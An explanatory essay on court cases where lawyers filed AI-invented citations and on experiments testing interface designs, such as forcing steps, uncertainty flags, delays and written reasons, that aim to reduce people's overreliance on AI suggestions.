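In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), a lawyer trying to stop a woman's deportation to India filed a brief containing quotations that didn't exist in the Supreme Court decisions he cited. He told the court that he had lost three working days to a respiratory infection and had "rushed to make the filing deadline". He had thought about asking for an extension but expected the court to dislike the request, since his client had asked for emergency relief. He also admitted knowing that AI tools invent quotations.

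Anne Nardacci, the federal judge in the case, answered that he could have asked for a short extension. She found that he had acted in bad faith but fined him only $1,000, below the usual range of $1,500 to $15,000, partly because of the expedited timeline and his illness. His prompt confession also counted in his favour. But the deadline can't explain everything he did. The government pointed out the false quotations two days after he filed the brief, and he still hadn't corrected them at a hearing four days later.

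In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a military health coverage case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer filed a brief that contained invented quotations and misdescribed several decisions. He first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft through a clerical error, and didn't mention AI. Later, under oath, he said that while working on several filings he had accidentally saved one over another, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. He said he had meant to check the text and "could have sworn" that he had edited it.

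If his account is true, this was a case of deferred verification. The court rejected his claim that the conduct was unintentional, because he had chosen to use the tool and told his assistant to file the result. It held that a lawyer who hands research and writing to AI assumes the risk of invented legal authority. The court limited the penalty to a public reprimand because he had already suffered serious professional consequences.

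In the third case, *United States v. McGee* (2025), a court-appointed defence lawyer in Alabama cited non-existent cases in a motion to postpone a trial, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* reports that he said he had drafted the motion "under time pressure and difficult personal circumstance". He was at a hospital with a relative when he learned that the court had moved up a conference. The judge called the misconduct "more than mere recklessness" and fined him $5,000, according to Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings*.

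### Why the excuses are weak evidence

All three lawyers may well have been telling the truth about time pressure, but they had a reason to blame it even if they weren't rushed. A rushed lawyer sounds less culpable than a careless one, and in *Kaur* the short timeline helped reduce the fine.

Lawyers' explanations, even if honest, can't show that hurry makes invented citations more likely, because nobody counts the hurried filings that lawyers checked. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* drew on court records of lawyers who had been caught. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but it also contains only failures.

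Lawyers' explanations for invented citations don't show whether rushing raises the risk unless we also know what share of all filings is rushed. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers caught with invented citations say they were rushed. If lawyers prepare 60% of all filings in a rush, rushed filings are no more likely than others to contain invented citations. If they prepare only 20% in a rush, rushed filings are six times as likely as others to contain them.

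Hurry could also have led these lawyers to use AI without being the reason they didn't check its work. Looking up a quotation usually takes a few minutes, and a false one can have serious consequences. Suppose one AI-drafted brief in five contains an invention, a 30-minute check finds 95% of them, and the other side notices half of those left in a brief. If a lawyer who is caught loses 40 hours, the check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 2,400 = 228 minutes. Ignoring the time needed for corrections, skipping the check makes sense under the rule in the first section only if a minute before the deadline is worth more than 7.6 ordinary minutes.

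A minute could be worth that much if the lawyer would otherwise miss the deadline and harm the client. It therefore matters whether the lawyer in *Kaur* could have had an extension, which would have given him time to check. He never asked for one, so the case shows what he feared the court would say but not how much time he could have had.

Researchers could get better evidence by checking the citations in a random sample of filings, including those nobody had complained about, and comparing filings written under short deadlines with those written under long ones. Courts already record when they set a deadline and when a brief arrives. Researchers would still need to find out which lawyers had used AI, but the lawyers in *Kaur* and *Fivehouse* admitted it only when a judge questioned them.

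## Interfaces that require thought before acceptance

The government lawyer in *Fivehouse* said he had meant to check the AI's text, but he could file it without doing so. A cognitive forcing function is a design step that makes people think about a decision before they can accept a recommendation. It applies even if they forget to check or don't think checking is worth the time.

### From diagnostic time-outs to AI advice

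The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt a routine before a mistake becomes hard to undo. According to *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a medical review, Pat Croskerry proposed cognitive forcing strategies for doctors. These prompts interrupt automatic reasoning at a point chosen in advance. In a diagnostic time-out, for example, a doctor whose patient hasn't responded to asthma treatment stops to ask not only which drug to add but whether the patient has asthma at all. Knowing about bias does little by itself to protect doctors, because they are most exposed to it when they believe the diagnosis is settled.

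The results in medicine are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases after training in cognitive errors and how to counter them. In another study, training medical students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Both studies tested training, which people have to remember to apply, whereas software can impose the step every time.

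### Three ways to hold back the AI's suggestion

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. People chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavours were. On a quarter of the questions, the AI missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that didn't need replacing.

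The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- The suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button to see it.
- The person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- A message said the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another version had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who each answered 13 questions with each of two versions. It left out 49 others who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate.

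| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: copied the whole swap | – | 30% | 26% |
| AI wrong: whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: whole swap right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

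Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points when people chose which ingredient to remove. For the whole swap, overreliance fell by four points, which could easily be due to chance. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people without an AI still did much better than those who faced forcing, so forcing only partly offset the harm from bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

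Forcing also failed to raise overall accuracy, and the averages suggest this was because it made people a little less likely to benefit from good advice. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, then when the AI was right, people must have removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs, although a gap this small could be chance.

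Rough figures suggest that these designs made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad, and didn't just make them use the AI less. Someone who never clicks the button can't follow the suggestion behind it. If that were the whole explanation, people would have moved towards the no-AI results by the same proportion whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was wrong, forcing closed nearly half the gap between the ordinary designs and no AI (from 8% to 27%, with 49% for no AI). When it was right, forcing closed only about a sixth of the gap (from 72% to 67%, with about 40% for no AI).

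### Who disliked the extra step and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant. They found the task about equally difficult with both kinds of design.

Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this on a correlation, since people handled wrong suggestions best when using the systems they liked and trusted least. But someone who notices that an AI is wrong has good reason to trust it less, so the correlation might appear even if the extra step annoyed nobody.

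The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a trait describing how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the half who enjoyed it more, the forcing designs cut overreliance on the AI when choosing which ingredient to remove from 77% to 57%. In the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the first half improved significantly on the whole swap. That half also trusted the AI less with the forcing designs (3.56 against 3.89), while the other half's trust didn't change. The two reductions in overreliance, 20 points and 13, are close enough that the trait may matter less than the separate results suggest.

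These results come from one low-stakes task, and not all later studies have found the same. In an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), De Jong, Paananen and colleagues showed people only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On tasks like these, a full explanation may make a wrong answer easy to spot, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiment. In such cases, an interface that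 helps people check the answer reduces overreliance more than one that makes them work for it.

### Questions about the AI's plan

A meal swap is a single choice, but an error in a long draft could be anywhere. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) therefore attached the forcing step to the AI's plan, a short list of its proposed steps for writing the text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing 971 words of product reviews. The researchers prepared the plans and drafts in advance and put one error in each of three plans: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

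Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. What came next depended on their group:

- **No forcing step (60 people).** They clicked a Proceed button.
- **Assumptions (45 people).** They picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in proposing it, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if (50 people).** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
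- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question.

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants wrote feedback accepting work that contained a seeded error. Participants couldn't edit the draft or send it to anyone, so the experiment measured whether they noticed problems, not whether they would have used the text.

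Overreliance was lowest among people asked the assumptions question and highest among those asked the what-if question, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked Proceed. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results support this only relative to the what-if question.

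A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. It estimates that people correctly judged whether there was an error 33% of the time with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with no forcing step and 58% with the what-if question. The unadjusted results rank these four conditions in the opposite order. They also show lower accuracy on tasks with errors than on tasks without them, while the adjusted results show higher accuracy on tasks with errors.

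The adjusted analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right and right ones as wrong, which would explain both reversals. Accuracy would then be about 67% with the assumptions question, 58% with both questions, 48% with no forcing step and 42% with the what-if question. Even then, the evidence that the assumptions question improves accuracy over no forcing step is mixed. One test gave p = 0.002, but another, which corrected for the number of comparisons, gave p = 0.33.

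The step had little measurable effect on how people felt about the work. The four groups did not differ significantly in overall workload (p = 0.39) or in how much critical thinking they said they had done (p = 0.61). People found the two questions together more helpful than either one alone, although they were not significantly better at spotting errors with both.

The closest proxy for trust was whether people changed their rating of the AI's work after the step. More people changed their rating with the assumptions question than with the Proceed button, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. The measure also counted changes in either direction, so it can't show whether people came to trust the AI less.

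Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions could help. One participant had skimmed the draft about product reviews and didn't know where to start checking. The question about assumptions led them to reread a step in the plan, and they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it didn't have. But both questions are about steps in the plan, so they are probably less useful for noticing a step the AI left out.

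### Checking that people can skip

Other interfaces make checking easier but let people skip it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for researchers who ask an AI about scientific papers. The interface splits the AI's answer into separate claims and matches them to claims and evidence in the papers. When someone clicks on a claim in the answer, the interface highlights the matching claim from a paper. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

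The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI drafts of about 300 words. The drafts discussed four papers on Mars exploration. Each person edited one draft in PaperTrail and the other in an ordinary interface that linked the AI's sentences to passages in the papers. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

PaperTrail lowered average trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015), but people didn't edit its text any more than before. The researchers measured reliance as

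reliance = 1 − (word changes ÷ words in the longer version)

after removing common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also found PaperTrail harder to use, rating its usability 4.48 compared with 5.05.

The result shows that people can become more wary of an AI and still leave most of its text alone, but it doesn't show overreliance. Reliance in this sense, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show whether anyone checked the text. The drafts also had no seeded errors, so nobody knows how many changes they needed.

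More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time in their comments. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." PaperTrail worsened the shortage by taking about 90 seconds to answer a new question, so someone who typed four of their own could have spent six of the 20 minutes waiting. Everyone had the same suggested time with both interfaces, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have edited more with longer to work.

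Martin-Boyle and colleagues discuss PaperTrail as an example of a cognitive forcing function, but people could finish the task without opening any claims, and some did. Of the 38 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded 12, some of them because they had spent less than ten minutes on each task and had not used the interface's features. This is a normal way to clean data, but it removes some of the people who skip an optional check.

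No experiment has compared PaperTrail's optional links with a version that made people open them. Requiring people to open the links would have reached those who skipped them, but it would have taken time from people who already felt they had too little.

### Annoyance, lost time and habit

In the short experiments, the extra step annoyed people only mildly. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one person called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful", but most preferred having one of the two questions to having none. People at work may be less patient. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. Buçinca and colleagues expect that some users will resist systems with forcing functions.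 Neither experiment let participants switch the step off or move to another tool, so the ratings don't measure how many would have done so.

A more serious objection is that a forcing step also affects the outputs that were right. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs raised the share of people who removed the right ingredient by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and seem to have lowered it by about five points when it was right. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the change in accuracy is roughly

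0.19e − 0.05(1 − e)

Forcing people to think before accepting suggestions produces more right answers overall only if more than about 21% of the suggestions are wrong. Many everyday tools are wrong less often than that. If one suggestion in 20 were wrong, forcing people to think about 1,000 suggestions would produce about ten more right answers where the AI was wrong and about 48 fewer where it was right. The step would still be worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is plausible when the mistake is missing an emergency but not when it is choosing the wrong meal. A 30-second wait before each of the 1,000 suggestions would also add more than eight hours.

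People may also get used to the step and complete it without thinking. The assumptions question had no right or wrong answer, so a tired user could pick the first option and move on. *Who Does What*, a paper on the roles people give to AI in decisions, cites findings that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and links them to "alert fatigue" among physicians. But the security dialogs that made people interact with the important text still worked after minutes of repetition.

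The AI experiments were too short to settle this. The meal study took 15 minutes on average, and the writing and PaperTrail studies each used a single session. None followed people for days or weeks, unlike the app-store experiment on security warnings, which found that people's attention faded.

None of the three had a real deadline either. PaperTrail's 20 minutes were only a suggestion, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure at work could change how much effort people put into the questions. The closest evidence comes from the alien puzzles, where people working with timers overrelied less if they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which one of the meal designs also required. But those timers didn't force anyone to stop.

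### Asking only about uncertain outputs

If a forcing step helps more when an output is wrong than when it is right, designers can use it mainly where errors are likely. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing designs for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* similarly recommends adding friction, such as an extra click, at critical points.

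*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version called selective friction, in which the person always sees the AI's prediction, but a yellow flag appears beside it when the model is uncertain. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is highest when the model assigns each answer a 50% probability and zero when it assigns one answer 100%. The flag requires less of people than the steps in the meal and writing experiments, because they can carry on without responding to it. The design assumes that users have learned what the flag means and that the model's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors.

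The meal results give a rough idea of what a good flag could achieve. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and that the system flags 100 suggestions, including 40 of the wrong ones. A forcing step on the flagged suggestions would produce about eight more right answers where the AI was wrong and three fewer where it was right. The net gain would be about five right answers, compared with a net loss of about 38 if the step applied to every suggestion. In general, the step improves accuracy if more than about 21% of the flagged suggestions are wrong, however reliable the tool is overall.

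There is less evidence that people would use such flags well. One of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment resembled selective friction because it showed the AI's confidence only when the AI was unsure. People did not do significantly better with it than with the plain explanation. A flag may therefore need to come with a step that people must complete before they can accept the AI's answer.

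In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, asking people about fewer actions didn't make them better at refusing the ones that went too far. But the prompts asked only for approval, and neither this experiment nor the meal study compared using a forcing step on every output with using it only on flagged outputs.

The system would not flag errors that the model makes confidently. In the example, ten of the 50 wrong suggestions reach the user unflagged, and the user may take the missing flag as a sign that they are safe. If people followed those ten more readily as a result, this would cancel some of the gain from flagging the other 40. The risk is probably greater with drafts and plans than with yes-or-no predictions, because a plan that leaves out a necessary step may contain nothing that looks uncertain.

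## Delaying the output or changing when it appears

A simpler approach than a forcing step is just to delay the output, so that people have a chance to think before they see it. Whether this helps depends on how much time they have and how they use it.

### Chatbot access at the start or the end of a task

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* varied both chatbot access and available time. Its 393 participants each played a city council member in a town with contaminated water. The company responsible had offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether to accept the offer, using seven documents that ranged from a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs to a campaign group's pamphlet.

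They had either 10 or 30 minutes. (In a pilot test with no time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.) Some could use a chatbot throughout the task, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some never. The chatbot had access to the documents.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument from a fixed list, each reference to a document and each assessment of how trustworthy a source was. They lost a point for each fabrication, repeated argument or writing error. An AI graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand.

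| Average essay score | Chatbot in first third | Chatbot throughout | Chatbot in last third | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People with 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those with 30 minutes did better if they started without it. The evidence that the best timing depended on the time available is strong (p < 0.001), but the evidence for differences between specific groups is weaker. At 10 minutes, both groups that started with the chatbot significantly outscored the group that got it last, but not the group that never had it. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly.

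Combining the groups makes the pattern clearer. People who started with the chatbot scored about 1.3 points higher than the others at 10 minutes and about 1.2 points lower at 30 minutes. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points, based on the published standard errors.

In the 30-minute sessions, the first-third and last-third groups both had ten minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, so any real gap between their scores comes from the order, not from how long people worked alone. People who started with the chatbot may have settled on a view early. Those who had it throughout opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those who never had it, and remembered less of what the documents said.

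At most 15% of people in any group copied the chatbot's text directly, and many used the chatbot only to summarise or clarify the documents. Pasting in unread text therefore doesn't seem to explain the lower scores at 30 minutes.

The experiment had no deliberately planted errors, so it can't show whether timing affects how well people catch mistakes. Arguments from the chatbot also scored as highly as arguments the writer had worked out. The higher scores at 10 minutes may therefore reflect how quickly the chatbot supplied arguments rather than better thinking by the people who used it.

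### Whether to work alone first

Common advice is to try a task yourself before asking an AI. At 30 minutes, people who did so scored the same as people who never had the chatbot. The benefit came from working alone, and using the chatbot afterwards didn't raise their scores.

Late access to the chatbot made the essays less one-sided. The difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer averaged 4.41 without the chatbot and 3.42 with late access, although the two groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favour, which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. They may have reconsidered the decision, or just added a list of pros after reaching their conclusion.

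The same advice seems to backfire when people have 10 minutes. The last-third group had the chatbot for only about the final three minutes, and 38% of them used it little or not at all. The writer from the first section, with a report due in 10 minutes, would probably do better to start with the AI.

If the gap between the first-third and last-third groups changed steadily with the time available, the order would stop mattering at about 22 minutes, close to the 20 minutes people took without time pressure. Two time limits aren't enough to establish a threshold, but it seems reasonable to work alone first only when the time available is about what the task normally takes.

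Showing people the evidence first also doesn't necessarily teach them to judge better later. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised checking health claims, some seeing an AI's answer first and others seeing the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and possibly slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). However, the AI was always right during practice, so participants never had to reject a wrong answer, and the two versions differed in more than the order.

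### A first answer before the advice

Working alone first can also mean just giving a quick answer before the AI's appears. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people who judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. In one part of the experiment, its answer appeared with the photos. In another, people answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answer.

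When people saw a wrong answer from the AI, they gave it as their own 28% of the time if it had appeared with the photos and 16% of the time if it had appeared after their first answer. This comparison makes answering first look more effective at reducing the adoption of wrong advice than it was, because the 28% includes people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway. The 16% leaves them out, since people who made the same mistake in their first answer never saw the AI's advice.

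The published percentages make it possible to count everyone.

| Share of final answers that were wrong | Unaided first answers | AI shown with the photos | Own answer first, AI shown if it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| AI wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| All pairs | 11.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

When people answered first, they made more mistakes on the pairs the AI got wrong and fewer on the pairs it got right. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. An AI answer that appears only when it differs from the person's may be harder to ignore than one that is always on the screen.

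People were still fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. They switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. However, only nine of the 120 pairs came with wrong advice, so the result may depend heavily on those particular faces.

In the alien puzzles and one of the meal designs, people also answered first, but they saw the advice whether or not it disagreed with their answer. The face-matching result may therefore not apply to those designs, but it does show that recording a first answer is not enough to protect people from wrong advice.

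In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose whether to see the AI's answer. The participants asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Their overall accuracy was no better.

### When the only change is a wait

In both of those experiments, people also had something to do before the AI's answer appeared, so neither shows the effect of a delay on its own. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the wait in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people three short tasks, such as writing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, and a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each reply.

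The wait did not significantly change how many requests people sent or how often they copied and pasted text. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request. A few others put more into each request to avoid waiting again.

The paper on the chatbot-access experiment suggests slowing an AI's responses so that people can form their own thoughts first. The experiment gives this idea little support, although it didn't measure how carefully people read the replies or whether they caught errors.

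An older experiment without AI tested short delays more directly. Researchers gave 3,667 people in the UK five reasoning questions with tempting wrong answers and compared ways of making them think harder. Some participants saw a prompt to consider their answer carefully and couldn't submit it for 10 or 20 seconds. They did no better than the control groups.

### Writing down a reason

Other participants in that experiment had to explain each answer in at least one sentence, and they scored slightly higher than the controls, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers combined the two control groups, but when they tested against each control group separately, it was significant for only one.

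Explaining an answer may also help less once people have committed to it. Another group had to answer within five seconds, then reconsider for at least ten seconds and explain their final answers, which were no better than the control group's.

Asking people to give reasons for their decisions had a much larger effect on whether they accepted AI suggestions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis. An AI then gave each student eight suggested revisions, four of them deliberately flawed. One of these cited invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

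Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than those who didn't (41% compared with 65%) and more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%). Having to give reasons therefore made students more selective. By contrast, the forcing designs in the meal experiment seem to have led people to miss some good advice.

One reason may be that students had to explain their decision whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither choice was easier. In the emissions experiment, accepting a figure was the easier choice for the people who had to type in corrections.

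But Tao and colleagues found that many of the written reasons were superficial, and students still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Half of the suggestions were flawed, an unusually high share. The experiment also had no group that waited without writing, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from writing and how much from the extra time.

These experiments suggest that how much time passes matters less than whether people use it to form a view. Students who had to give a reason and council members who read the documents for 20 minutes had something to work out, while people waiting for a chatbot did not. Giving a quick first answer, as in the face-matching task, may involve no more thought than people would have given anyway.

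The evidence for this distinction comes mostly from comparing different tasks. The waits were also much shorter than the time people spent reading alone. A wait of several minutes might have more effect, but people might not tolerate it.

### How long people will wait

*To Use or Not to Use* found that people often misjudged whether a slow tool was worth waiting for. Participants had to colour in a grid of 225 squares as fast as possible, either by hand or by waiting for a tool to fill it in and then correcting the tool's mistakes. The tool took up to 210 seconds and got up to 75% of the squares wrong. Participants knew the wait and the error rate in advance, which users of real AI tools usually don't.

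Someone who needs 180 seconds to fill in the grid by hand and 50 seconds to correct the tool's mistakes should be willing to wait up to 130 seconds for its output. In the paper's example, a participant with these times would wait only 45 seconds. Participants were especially likely to give up too soon on tools that took 25 to 100 seconds and got 5% to 15% of the squares wrong. About two-thirds said they had estimated how long each method would take, but 39% mentioned a gut feeling about what was tolerable. One participant compared the wait to a 30-second YouTube advertisement.

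A delay meant to encourage reflection could therefore lead people to abandon a useful tool. The delay would do the most harm under a deadline, when people have little time to spare.

The paper also reports "overreliance", but uses the word to mean choosing the tool when working by hand would be faster. This happened mainly with fast tools that made many mistakes and accurate tools that were very slow. The response scale may explain part of it. For a given error rate, participants chose the longest wait they would accept, starting from zero. If the scale had no option for "never", someone who didn't want the tool would have been counted as willing to use it when there was no wait.

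Participants in this experiment had to correct every square before they could finish, so nobody could accept a wrong output. The experiment therefore shows how waiting affects people's choice of tool, but not how well they check what the tool produces.

### Whether a slow tool seems more careful

A delay could even make people less critical if they take it as a sign that the AI is thinking hard. In the chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues, the same model wrote all the replies, yet people rated them as more thoughtful after a longer wait. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. About 31% of those who noticed a delay thought the AI was thinking or processing.

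But neither people's trust in the information nor the amount they copied changed significantly, so a reply can seem more thoughtful without people becoming more willing to use it. Some people also reacted badly to the longest wait and wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

Other research is divided. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display its "thinking" often took the time it spent as a sign of effort, which affected how much they trusted it and whether they intended to follow its suggestions. *Worth the Wait* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Efendić and colleagues that people also see a slow algorithm as making more effort, but don't give it credit because they think prediction should be easy for a computer. Both findings could be true if people expect a computer to predict a number instantly but to need time to give personal advice.

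None of these findings shows that people accept more wrong answers after a wait, but the risk is plausible. A designer who adds an artificial delay could increase that risk by disguising the reason for the delay, as the message about processing the image did in the meal experiment. Tan and colleagues warn that such delays can be deceptive, and recommend telling people when a pause is deliberate or letting them control it. A message asking people to work out their own answer while they wait would be more honest and would give them something useful to do.
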